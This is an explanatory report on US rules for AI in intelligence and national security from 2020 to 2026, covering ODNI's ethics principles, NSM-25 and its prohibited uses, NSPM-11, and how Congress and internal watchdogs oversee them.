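# US rules on artificial intelligence in intelligence and national security, 2020 to 2026

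## Who makes these rules and whom they bind

Since 2020 the US government has issued a series of rules on how its intelligence and national security agencies may use artificial intelligence (AI), beginning with a set of ethics principles that year. Nearly all of these rules come from the executive branch, bind only that branch, and can be changed by its officials. In October 2024 President Biden signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose companion framework banned some uses of AI and attached safeguards to others. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026).

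### The Intelligence Community and its uses of AI

The Intelligence Community (IC) consists of 18 organisations, known as elements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) are independent agencies, and the other 16 elements are within six departments. Nine of those are in the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. They include the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Some elements are small parts of large organisations. For example, only the Intelligence Branch of the FBI belongs to the IC.

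The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates all 18 US intelligence agencies, and the Office of the DNI (ODNI) issues policy for them, but the DNI does not run the departments that house most of them. The NSA therefore receives AI policy from both the Secretary of War and the DNI, and NSM-25 required it to report on its AI work to both.

These agencies collect far more than their staff can read or listen to, and much of the AI they describe in public is for sorting it. Defense One (2026) reported that David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026 that the agency was looking at how AI could help it triage much more of its intake. That intake includes intercepted communications and signals from radar and weapons. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) noted in a records request that NSA officials have also spoken of speech-to-text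 and of speaker identification, which picks out a person by voice. Ewbank (2024) wrote for the Aspen Institute that the CIA uses AI for triage, translation and transcription, and a large language model to summarise open-source material. The CIA's deputy director said in a speech that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and that year used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

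Mistakes matter much more in some of these tasks than in others. An analyst who knows the language can catch a bad translation, but a system that wrongly flags a caller or traveller as suspicious may lead to surveillance of that person, who is unlikely to learn why. NSM-25 listed inappropriate surveillance and profiling among the harms that biased AI could cause.

### National security systems

Whether a given AI rule applies usually depends on the computer system in which the AI runs. The key category is the national security system, which Congress defined in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), part of the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2018) for information security. It covers any information system that an agency, or a contractor on its behalf, uses or operates, provided that the system meets at least one of these tests:

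- it involves intelligence activities;
- it involves cryptologic activities related to national security;
- it involves command and control of military forces;
- it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
- it is critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission;
- procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

Congress made an exception for routine business systems such as payroll, finance and logistics. The exception applies only to the "critical to a mission" test, so a payroll system that permanently holds classified information still counts as a national security system.

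Civilian departments can have national security systems too, because the tests concern the system and not its owner. A week after NSPM-11, President Trump signed NSPM-12, a separate memorandum on protecting such systems from attack (White House, *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*, 2026). He addressed it to many officials, including the Secretaries of Agriculture and Education. He assigned oversight of civilian agencies' compliance to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for the government.

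The Office of Management and Budget also writes the AI rules for civilian government. Its current memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system. It also exempts elements of the intelligence community from some requirements that would otherwise apply to their other systems. A footnote refers agencies to other policies, including the intelligence community's 2020 ethics principles, but its examples do not include NSM-25, which was still in force at the time.

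One reason for the separation is secrecy. Much of the civilian regime relies on disclosure. Agencies publish AI strategies, list their AI uses in an inventory and, where practicable, release their code. An intelligence agency could hardly do the same without exposing its methods. Another reason is that Congress had already divided authority over information security, putting the Secretary of War and the DNI in charge of the most sensitive systems in the War Department and the IC, respectively. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes both AI in national security systems and AI within the IC from the inventory, so the public list need not include any AI used by the CIA or the NSA.

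The rules for national security systems are separate from the civilian rules but can still be similar. Biden's staff designed the 2024 Framework, the companion to NSM-25, as a counterpart to OMB's civilian memorandum of that year. NSPM-11 likewise calls for a policy on AI in national security systems that matches M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". That policy was due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, but no published version was easy to find in early December.

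The two presidents' memorandums cover slightly different sets of agencies. NSM-25 applied to the agencies of the IC, and to any other agency when it used AI as a component of a national security system, but excluded the Executive Office of the President. NSPM-11 applies to a "national security enterprise", which consists of the Department of War, the IC, any other agency that builds or runs a national security system, and agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role". The last phrase is broad enough to cover an agency that has no such system. Neither memorandum directly regulates private companies, though NSPM-11 affects them through their government contracts.

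### Which document outranks which

The table lists the six kinds of document in this field, from hardest to easiest to undo. Congress can override any of them by statute, within constitutional limits.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Who can undo it, apart from Congress | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Courts, if it breaches the Constitution | The definition of a national security system |
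| Executive order | The President | The same or any later President; courts, if it is unlawful | Executive Order 12333, on intelligence activities |
| Presidential memorandum | The President | The same or any later President; courts, if it is unlawful | NSM-25, NSPM-11 |
| OMB memorandum | The Director of OMB | The Director or the President | M-25-21 |
| Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) | The DNI | The DNI or the President | ICD 505, on AI |
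| Agency directive | The head of a department or agency | That head or the President | Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons |

Executive orders and presidential memoranda have the same rank, since both bind agencies as instructions from the President. They differ mostly in form. Executive orders carry numbers, appear in the Federal Register and cite the President's authority, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) explains. A national security memorandum can stay partly or wholly secret. NSM-25 had a classified annex, and NSPM-11 ordered one.

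A President's directive does not lapse when that President leaves office. A July 1990 directive on the security of these systems remained in force until NSPM-12 rescinded it. Revoking a document also does not automatically remove what officials have built on it. Biden issued NSM-25 to carry out a section of Executive Order 14110, his general order on AI of October 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump revoked that order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation nullified the order but did not address the actions that agencies had taken under it, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. OMB's civilian memorandum of 2024 lasted another ten weeks, and NSM-25 lasted more than 16 months. Trump's June 2026 memorandum, by contrast, rescinds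 NSM-25 "and associated guidance", without listing that guidance, and orders agencies to bring their own policies into line.

Lower documents are also weaker because they cannot change the law above them. Trump could give the Department of Defense only a secondary title, "Department of War", by executive order. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on AI, so a Director can rewrite M-25-21 but cannot choose to have no such memorandum. The DNI's directives have no comparable basis in an AI statute. An archived list of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* carries a notice that IC policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

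### Older limits on intelligence work

Many laws already governed intelligence work when the AI rules arrived. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, assigns duties to the IC's elements and sets general principles for collecting, keeping and sharing intelligence. ODNI explains that an element may conduct intelligence activities concerning U.S. persons (broadly, citizens, permanent residents and US organisations) only under procedures that its head has established and the Attorney General has approved. Surveillance statutes add further limits. The best known is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, whose Section 702 governs a large programme that targets foreigners abroad but also collects Americans' communications. These laws apply whether a person or a machine does the work, so an AI rule either repeats them or adds to them. NSPM-11's ban on using AI for "unauthorized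 or unlawful surveillance" mostly repeats them, because such surveillance was already unlawful. The 2024 Framework added to them by requiring agencies to test AI systems for accuracy before relying on them for high-impact uses. The older law deals much more with how agencies obtain and handle information than with whether a machine has interpreted it correctly.

### Enforcement without a right to sue

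Both presidential memoranda close with the same clause (section 8(c) in NSM-25 and section 7(c) in NSPM-11), which provides that the memorandum gives no one a "right or benefit" that a court could enforce against the government or its officials. OMB similarly states in a footnote to M-25-21, which governs agencies' own use of AI, that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public.

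The clause reflects the purpose of these documents, which is to let a President direct subordinates, who answer to the President if they disobey. A private person can sue the government only on a claim that the law recognises, usually under a statute or the Constitution, and the clause blocks the argument that a breach of the memorandum supplies one. Suppose that in 2025 an agency had run a high-impact system without the tests that the 2024 Framework required, and the system had wrongly flagged someone. That person could not have sued over the missing tests alone. They could have sued if the surveillance that followed violated the Fourth Amendment or a statute, but they would first have had to find out about a classified programme.

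Outsiders have used other laws instead. In April 2024 the ACLU sued under the Freedom of Information Act to make the agencies process its request for NSA records on AI. Its complaint also cites the intelligence community's ethics principles and their commitment to transparency, but only as supporting points (ACLU 2024).

Supervision falls to officials inside the government and to Congress. NSM-25 relied heavily on reporting. Agency heads had to report to the President on their work under it every year for at least five years, agencies had to send the national security adviser an annual inventory of high-impact uses, and privacy and civil liberties officials had to report their findings to their superiors. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for lawful use, and leaves reporting requirements on AI use to a policy that was due in September.

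Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs, do not depend on either memorandum. In August 2021 the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA began a joint evaluation of how the NSA was building AI into its signals intelligence, as the ACLU noted in its request. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, discussed AI at a public forum in July 2024, where Bogen gave evidence (*Full Statement of Miranda Bogen*, 2024). The board can only advise, and it lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed three members. Congressional committees have stronger tools, since they can demand briefings and Congress can withhold money, but much of what they learn about intelligence programmes stays classified. The public therefore might not learn that a breach of these rules had been found, or whether it was corrected or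 ignored.

### The documents from 2020 to 2026

| Date | Document | Issued by | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI ethics principles and framework | ODNI | Ethical guidance for the IC |
| December 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | President Trump | Principles for trustworthy AI in civilian agencies |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | General AI order that called for NSM-25; Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
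| 28 March 2024 | M-24-10 | OMB | Safeguards for AI in civilian government, until April 2025 |
| 24 October 2024 | NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework | President Biden and his national security staff | Prohibited and high-impact uses, until 5 June 2026 |
| 17 January 2025 | ICD 505 | DNI | AI policy for the whole IC; the DNI's office later amended it |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | President Trump | Review of inherited AI policies |
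| 3 April 2025 | M-25-21 | OMB | Current civilian rules, in place of M-24-10 |
| 2026 | Directive on AI | Department of Homeland Security | Prohibitions that an official can waive |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 | President Trump | Current memorandum on AI in national security, in place of NSM-25 |
| 12 June 2026 | NSPM-12 | President Trump | Cybersecurity of national security systems |
| 29 September 2026 | Executive Order 14434 | President Trump | "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" |

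Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Trump disliked the word "artificial". "It's very powerful," he said on the morning of the signing, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the order sets no such threshold. Its full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term also covers modest systems such as a simple translation tool.

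The order applies to correspondence, websites, reports, policies and other non-statutory documents, but does not require agencies to rewrite older ones. NSPM-11 and the statutes still use the word "AI". Black Engineer reported that the Navy told its commands to check their public material within 30 days but to keep using the old terms when citing existing laws.

So far only the name has changed, but the legal definition might change too. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) advises businesses to watch for its effect on the current one, in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). NSPM-11 takes its definition of AI from the same provision, so if Congress rewrote it, the memorandum's scope could change without the President amending the memorandum.

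## The 2020 ethics principles and framework of the Intelligence Community

On 23 July 2020 ODNI published two short documents on the ethical use of AI, which John Ratcliffe, then the DNI, had approved the month before. The first, *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, contains six broad commitments. The second, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, is a six-page guide to applying them. Both documents are guidance, with no penalty for an agency that ignores them. In 2022, however, Congress required the DNI's policies on AI to be consistent with them.

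### Why ODNI wrote them

Defense Secretary Mark Esper approved ethics principles for military AI in February 2020, before the Intelligence Community (IC) released its own. Breaking Defense's *Intelligence Agencies Release AI Ethics Principles* (2020) traces the Defense Department's effort to a protest at Google, where employees urged the company to leave Project Maven, a contract for software that identifies objects in military video. In March, Ben Huebner, who headed ODNI's civil liberties, privacy and transparency office, told a conference that the IC's version would contain no surprises. But he said the IC could not simply copy someone else's text, according to Federal News Network.

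Intelligence agencies had used automated tools for decades. Huebner explained that the agencies' privacy and accuracy checks generally assumed that a tool's method of analysis stayed the same. A machine learning system can change as it learns from new data, without a person changing it. He worried less about a system built for one job than about one that worked so well that someone reused it for another without asking what data it had learned from.

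At the launch, Dean Souleles, ODNI's chief technology adviser, said that AI systems produce probabilities and do not always give the same output for the same input, according to FedScoop's *ODNI issues guiding principles for ethical artificial intelligence*. He said the agencies needed them anyway to cope with the volume of data.

Officials presented the documents as useful to the agencies themselves. Ratcliffe said in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020) that they would help guide "mission leads and data scientists". According to C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020), Huebner gave reporters the example of a Cabinet member who asks an intelligence briefer, "How do we know that?" Huebner said the briefer cannot reply that the algorithm said so.

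### The six principles

The IC makes these commitments:

- Respect the law and act with integrity. Agencies will respect human dignity, rights and freedoms, and will comply with the law and with policies that protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
- Transparent and accountable. They will be open with the public and with the officials who receive intelligence, as far as security and the law allow, and will identify who is responsible for AI and its outcomes.
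- Objective and equitable. They will take "affirmative steps" to find and reduce bias.
- Human-centered development and use. They will apply human judgment, especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties.
- Secure and resilient. They will follow best practice on reliability, security and accuracy, and limit an adversary's ability to influence their systems.
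- Informed by science and technology. They will work with each other and with outside researchers, and use advances from both the public and private sectors.

The first commitment adds little, since agencies already had to obey the law. The fourth goes further, but it does not require a person to take part in every decision (a "human in the loop"). Huebner had said in March that the aim was to work out where a person could do the most good and what that person needed to know.

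The principles supplement a general code of professional ethics that ODNI issued in 2014. They "do not modify or supersede applicable laws, executive orders, or policies", so an agency cannot rely on a principle to avoid following a binding rule.

### The ten topics of the framework

Data scientists, lawyers and privacy officers from across the IC drafted the framework, and ODNI wanted the same mix of people to use it together. It covers a system from the decision to build or buy it through its retirement. It has ten topics, each with a short explanation and a set of questions. The table paraphrases some of the most informative questions.

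| Topic | Examples of the questions |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the task need AI, or would another method carry less risk? What would false positives and false negatives mean for the mission and for the targets of the analysis? |
| Law and policy | Which authorities and contracts govern the data? Does combining data create new legal risks? |
| Human judgment | At what points, if any, must a person take part in the decision? Who is accountable, and does that person know it? |
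| Undesired bias | Do the data represent the intended setting? How much bias, and of what kind, is the team willing to accept? |
| Testing | What level of performance does the purpose require? What if a supplier keeps its methods secret? |
| Versions | Could an auditor tell which version was in use at a given moment, and what data it drew on? |
| Documentation | Has the team recorded the uses for which it designed the AI, and those for which it did not? |
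| Transparency | How does the agency mark outputs that came from AI? How did it verify the results independently? |
| Periodic review | How often should someone check the system? How much decline in performance is acceptable? |
| Stewardship | Who receives a complaint that the AI no longer meets the framework, and can that person stop its use? |

The fourth topic refers to "undesired" bias because agencies build some biases into their systems on purpose, for example to focus on foreign targets and to limit the collection of information about U.S. persons. ODNI defines undesired bias as bias that could weaken the analysis, harm individuals or affect civil liberties. Agencies should reduce it as far as practicable without undermining the AI's "efficacy and utility". A manager could therefore keep a known bias if removing it would make the system much less useful.

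In its framework, ODNI asks how adding an accountable person might itself introduce bias. For example, an officer who already suspects someone may accept a machine's warning about that person too readily.

### A speech-to-text tool and a second dialect

Huebner used speech-to-text software as an example to explain what a user needs to know. A tool trained mostly on one region's dialect would be much less accurate on another dialect of the same language, Huebner told reporters, according to Federal News Network.

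Suppose a transcription tool gets 5% of words wrong in the dialect it was trained on, but 25% wrong when a second team uses it on recordings from another region. (These figures are invented.) The transcripts look equally fluent, so an analyst who reads only the text may not notice that the tool has dropped a "not" or confused two place names.

Several of the framework's questions would expose the problem. The most direct, in the section on bias, is how relevant the training and evaluation data are to the data the system will process in operation. The documentation questions would also help if the first team had recorded that it built the tool for one region. In the section on versions, ODNI warns that a system with a new purpose may need retraining before anyone deploys it again.

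Other questions could make the tool seem more reliable than it is. For example, it would pass a check of whether the test data represent the training data, because both came from the first region. An overall error rate could also mislead. If nine-tenths of the test words came from the first dialect, the tool would get only 7% of all words wrong. The framework includes a question about choosing the correct metrics, but no instruction to measure each dialect separately.

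Once the team has found the problem, its managers decide what to do about it. They could retrain the tool, withdraw it, or use it only to pick out recordings for a linguist to hear. ODNI set no maximum error rate. One of the framework's questions is whether "those who use the AI" would tolerate the margin of error, which leaves that judgment to the analysts rather than the people on the recordings. The analyst must then decide how far to trust each transcript. The framework also gives no official the job of checking that the second team considered the questions.

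### "Not a checklist"

ODNI states at the start that the guide "is not a checklist" and that some of its concepts may not apply in every case. A few sentences are worded as requirements. Every system "must be tested for accuracy" before deployment, and it must be clear beforehand who will maintain it. But the guide sets no deadline, approval step or penalty. It also has no waiver procedure, since an agency can set a question aside without permission.

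There were good reasons in 2020 not to write a detailed list of rules. Souleles said it was "too early to define a long list of dos and don'ts" for such a fast-moving technology. Huebner pointed out that the Defense Department had written for one department, while ODNI had to write for the 17 agencies that then made up the IC, each with its own authorities and missions. Their uses of AI ranged from office tasks to highly sensitive analysis, and a list strict enough for the most sensitive work would have heavily burdened the other work.

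Questions can also help reviewers catch problems that no drafter foresaw. A list of forbidden uses would probably not have mentioned moving a transcription tool from one dialect to another. ODNI wrote the framework more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, but its questions about secretive suppliers and marking AI outputs apply equally well to chatbots.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, took the opposite view in comments to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. EPIC (2024) argued that the principles are so general that agencies can interpret them to fit whatever they decide to do, and that the framework "lacks teeth" because agencies apply it at their own discretion. It was most concerned about cases in which the principles conflict with an agency's mission, where it saw little reason to expect the principles to prevail without enforcement.

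EPIC pointed to the agencies' record of buying commercially available data about people for years without overarching rules. A partly declassified report found that ODNI did not know how much data the agencies were buying or what they did with it. EPIC's other main example was the Section 702 surveillance programme, where the surveillance court found "persistent and widespread" compliance problems even though the FBI had detailed rules for searching the data.

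The Section 702 example shows that binding rules do not guarantee compliance, so turning the framework's questions into duties would not have been enough. But a court outside the FBI could find and describe the Section 702 violations, and the 2020 documents created no such outside reviewer.

When reporters asked how ODNI would verify that agencies were following the guidance, Huebner pointed to documentation. Agencies would record each system's purpose, design, limits and changes, and their lawyers, inspectors general and privacy officers could then read the records. This check depends on staff writing useful records. The framework includes the question "How are you documenting the goals and risks?" but does not specify a form or date for the answer, or who must receive it. The public cannot see most of these records, so it has little way to tell whether the framework has ever changed or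 stopped a project.

Huebner also promised examples from different agencies and further versions of the framework, but ODNI does not appear to have published a second version. That weakens the case for flexibility, because the argument that detailed rules would be premature was reasonable in 2020 but less reasonable by 2024, when the agencies had four more years of experience.

### How Congress gave the guidance legal weight

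Congress acted in December 2022, through section 6702 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023. The section is now 50 U.S.C. 3334m. Its original text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6702*, gave the DNI three duties:

- to establish policies, standards and procedures on how the IC acquires, develops and uses AI, and to review them periodically;
- to ensure that these policies are consistent with the principles in the 2020 ethics guidance "or any successor guidance", and with any other principles that the DNI develops on the governance and reliable use of AI;
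- to advise the heads of IC elements on budgeting for AI.

Each element also had to name a senior official to lead its work on AI. The stated aim of the policies was "to accelerate and increase the adoption" of AI, so Congress was making the ethics guidance a condition of faster adoption. Congress set no deadline or minimum content.

It added both a year later, in an amendment reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 7513*. The DNI now had until 22 December 2024 to establish policies that did the following:

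- define a common vocabulary for AI;
- set minimum guidelines for evaluating models, such as when to monitor, retrain or retire them, how to audit them and when to test them against attack;
- set minimum guidelines for tracking other systems that would be affected when a model is retrained or retired;
- set minimum documentation requirements for AI from outside suppliers;
- set minimum standards for documenting synthetic and similar data used in training;
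- give guidance on acquiring models that others have trained and adapting them.

The DNI must review or revise each policy every year. Several of these items turn questions from 2020 into duties. For example, ODNI had left each team to consider what information to require from a supplier, but Congress told the DNI to set a minimum for everyone.

Congress amended the section again in December 2025. The current text, in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*, requires the IC's chief AI officer, or another officer whom the DNI designates, to set standards for testing models in proportion to risk. The standards must include benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation and cover fairness and lawfulness as well as performance. A benchmark that tested dialects separately would address the gap in the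 speech-to-text example, but the section does not require one. It also gives no date for the standards.

A pending bill would order a review of the IC's policies for labelling information that AI has generated or modified, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). How agencies mark AI outputs is another of the questions raised in 2020.

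Section 6702 gives the ethics guidance legal weight only indirectly. The U.S. Code requires the DNI to keep the DNI's policies consistent with the guidance, but does not extend that duty to each use of AI. A team that ignored the dialect problem would not breach the section, but a DNI who issued a policy abandoning human judgment where constitutional rights were at stake probably would. The guidance reaches individual agencies through the DNI's own orders, especially ICD 505, which makes following the guidance a minimum safeguard. The DNI signed that directive on 17 January 2025, 26 days after the deadline.

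The section contains no penalty and creates no express right to sue, so enforcement depends mostly on Congress. The words "or any successor guidance" also let a DNI rewrite the principles without asking Congress, and the policies would then have to be consistent only with the new text. The effect of withdrawing the guidance without replacing it is less clear, but the policies would arguably still have to be consistent with the 2020 guidance because the statute names it by title. In November 2026 the IC's website still listed both documents, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their titles, as ODNI's *SI Ethics* shows.

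## The uses of AI prohibited in October 2024

ODNI's 2020 ethics guidance gave agencies questions to consider about each AI system but did not prohibit any particular use. The first list of prohibited uses to cover national security agencies across the government appeared on 24 October 2024, in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the 2024 Framework), a companion to President Biden's memorandum NSM-25. The list barred agencies from using AI for nine purposes. It lost its force along with NSM-25 in June 2026, though other laws still forbid some of the conduct on it.

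### How an executive order led to the list

Executive Order 14110 exempted national security systems and left them to a later memorandum. On the day Biden signed the order, the ACLU objected that national security programmes carried some of the greatest risks. According to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), Section 4.8 required White House national security officials to write the memorandum, which had to guide agencies in adopting AI and address adversaries' potential use of it.

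NSM-25 aimed to keep the US ahead in developing AI, to use AI in national security "with appropriate safeguards", and to shape international rules. Much of it concerned industry, with orders on visas for AI specialists, power for data centres, weak points in the AI supply chain and voluntary testing of new models.

In Section 4.2 of the memorandum, Biden made agency heads responsible for monitoring and reducing the risks of their agencies' AI. He also ordered a framework that would specify, among other things, which activities posed "unacceptable levels of risk" and "shall be prohibited". The list itself appeared in the 2024 Framework, not in the memorandum. The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials just below cabinet rank, approved the Framework and could amend it.

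Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in Biden's White House, liked this arrangement. He wrote in Just Security's collection of expert reactions to the memorandum that the framework would be much easier to update than the memorandum as technology changed. A later committee could have weakened the list just as easily.

The 2024 Framework covered AI in national security systems, and M-24-10, OMB's civilian memorandum, covered other federal uses. The prohibitions applied to both existing and new systems, with no grace period. Exemptions covered controlled testing, trying out a product before buying it, and research not meant to produce a particular application for the agency. An agency could therefore study emotion-recognition software in a laboratory even if it could not use it on travellers.

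### The nine prohibitions

The list followed a general rule barring agencies from using AI in ways that broke domestic or international law or posed unacceptable risk. The table puts each prohibition in plain words and adds two invented examples. A use that was not on the list was not necessarily allowed. Another law might have forbidden it, or the 2024 Framework might have classed it as a high-impact use, which needed extra safeguards.

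| Agencies could not use AI to | A use the rule would have caught | A close variant it would have let through |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legal rights, such as free speech and assembly | Compiling files on everyone at a lawful anti-war march because they were there | Compiling files on the marchers who had also visited a hostile country |
| Unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | Finding a detainee's calls to a lawyer so that guards can cut them off | Finding classified passages in a former officer's manuscript, which the agency may lawfully withhold |
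| Unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion | A vetting tool that an agency designs to mark down Muslim applicants | A vetting tool that marks them down by accident, because of skewed training data |
| Detect, measure or infer a person's emotional state, except for "a lawful and justified reason" | Secretly scoring office staff for resentment, with no particular reason | Measuring stress in drone crews who have consented, to protect their health |
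| Infer religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or political identity from biometric data alone | Guessing from photographs of faces which travellers are gay | Guessing it from faces and social media posts together |
| Estimate collateral damage and casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained oversight | Using an untested model to count the civilians in a building before an airstrike | Using a rigorously tested model, with a trained officer overseeing the count |
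| Make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the US | Software that rejects an asylum claim by itself | Software that recommends rejection to an officer, who makes the decision |
| Issue intelligence reports based solely on AI outputs without a sufficient warning | An AI-written report with no label | The same report with a clear label |
| Remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | A computer that passes on a launch order with no officer involved | Software that sorts warning data for an officer to assess |

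No agency official could waive a prohibition. Chief AI officers could waive only the minimum practices for high-impact uses, and *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) also notes that prohibited uses were not eligible for waivers. The Deputies Committee could have changed the list of prohibited uses, and the President could have overridden it. An agency that wanted to do something close to a prohibited use would more likely have looked for a reading of the rules that allowed it.

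### The limiting words

The phrase "with the intent or purpose to" introduced the whole list, so it limited all nine prohibitions. The rule on discrimination, for example, did not cover a vetting tool that accidentally put one religious group at a disadvantage, however large the disadvantage. The 2024 Framework separately required agencies to look for accidental bias in high-impact systems and reduce it, but a chief AI officer could waive that requirement. Three months later the DNI signed a directive, ODNI's *ICD 505*, whose original text prohibited "unlawful discriminatory bias" in the Intelligence Community's AI and included no test of intent.

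Purpose is also hard to determine when one system has many uses. Suppose an agency used a general-purpose model to search social media for threats of violence, and an analyst then asked it to list everyone who had praised a particular march. The analyst may have had no legitimate purpose for that query, even though the agency had one for running the model. The sensible reading is that each query counted as a separate use with its own purpose, but the 2024 Framework did not settle this, and an agency could have argued that only the programme's purpose mattered.

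The word "solely" drew the most criticism. One rule prohibited tracking people solely for exercising their rights, so almost any second reason could exempt a case. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote in Just Security that agencies can usually point to some factor besides speech. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU also wrote there that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long evaded such limits by citing an additional basis, "however vague or unfounded".

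If a man calls for bombings online and then buys explosives, his words are part of the reason to watch him. A rule against giving any weight to speech might prevent that, which is a reason to have some limit such as "solely." Congress used the same word in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which a court may not treat a U.S. person as an agent of a foreign power solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects. But under that Act, the government must also show a judge probable cause. The 2024 Framework required no outside approval, and it did not say how strong a reason besides speech had to be. It could have required a second reason that would justify the tracking on its own. That would have let the agency watch the man with the explosives but not the marchers who had merely been abroad.

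The word "solely" had a similar effect in the rule on biometric data, which are measurements of the body such as a face, voice or fingerprint. An agency could not infer someone's religion from a face alone. If it also used the person's surname, it could argue that the rule no longer applied, even if the face contributed most to the result. The rule also left out sex and national origin, which the rule on discrimination covered, so an agency could have used a face alone to estimate either.

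The rules on free speech and legal counsel and on discrimination included the word "unlawfully". This made them almost circular, since they prohibited only what some other law already prohibited. Their scope would also have changed with that law. If a court had ruled a certain burden on speech constitutional, agencies could have used AI to impose it without any change to the 2024 Framework.

The ban on inferring emotions had the widest exception, which allowed the practice for "a lawful and justified reason". The only example given was supporting the health of government personnel who had consented, but the words "such as" left room for others. "Justified" must have meant something more than "lawful", or it would have been redundant, but the rule included no test for it and named no official to decide. An interrogator who wanted software to judge whether a detainee was frightened, or a border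 official looking for nervous travellers, could have called the reason justified. In practice, the rule may have required little more than that an agency have a reason.

Despite the caveat, Venkatasubramanian was encouraged that the list included emotion detection, a technology he regarded as already "fraught". He was more guarded about the memorandum as a whole, writing that time would tell whether its many exceptions were "real edge cases" or very large holes.

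### Existing law and new limits

As worded, the rules on free speech, legal counsel and discrimination restated existing law. They could still have been useful inside an agency, because an engineer is more likely to read a one-page list than constitutional case law, and because the 2024 Framework directed agencies to maintain ways for operators of high-impact systems to report prohibited uses.

The rule against tracking people for exercising their rights came close to restating existing law, but it did not contain the word "unlawfully". It could therefore have stopped some monitoring whose legality was uncertain. It protected only rights under the Constitution and applicable US law, so it probably did little for foreigners abroad, the main targets of US intelligence.

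The other prohibitions applied even when no other law was broken. An agency could not guess a person's religion from their face alone, even if no statute forbade it and it had no consequences for anyone. Nor could an agency let software make the final decision on an asylum claim, however accurate the software was. Toomey, who criticized the list overall, counted the immigration rule among the memorandum's good points. But the rule covered only the final decision. Patel noted that the rules for high-impact uses, which she found "more interesting" than the prohibitions, covered AI used in decisions on refugee status and asylum.

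Liang said the nuclear rule reiterated the Biden administration's stance that a human should always remain in the loop.

### Casualty estimates before an attack

Two of the nine entries were in effect conditions on how people and machines should work together. One covered estimates of civilian casualties and other collateral damage before "kinetic action" (physical force, such as an airstrike), as well as identifying whether noncombatants were present.

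Agencies could use AI for these estimates only if they met two conditions. They had to test the system rigorously for "well-defined uses" and throughout its life, and the trained people responsible for the estimates had to oversee it with "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The reference to well-defined uses would have mattered most when a system moved to a new setting. For example, if developers had tested a model on drone video of isolated farmhouses and commanders then wanted to use the model to count people in city apartment blocks, the earlier tests would not have satisfied the rule because they did not cover that use.

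The 2024 Framework set no maximum error rate and did not define "rigorous". It also did not specify whether the overseer had to make an independent estimate or could simply approve the machine's. An officer with an hour and access to the video can check an estimate properly, but one with 30 seconds and only a number on a screen can do little except accept it. Either review might have passed as "appropriate". The rule did not limit how many civilian deaths a commander could accept, which was a matter for the law of war and military policy.

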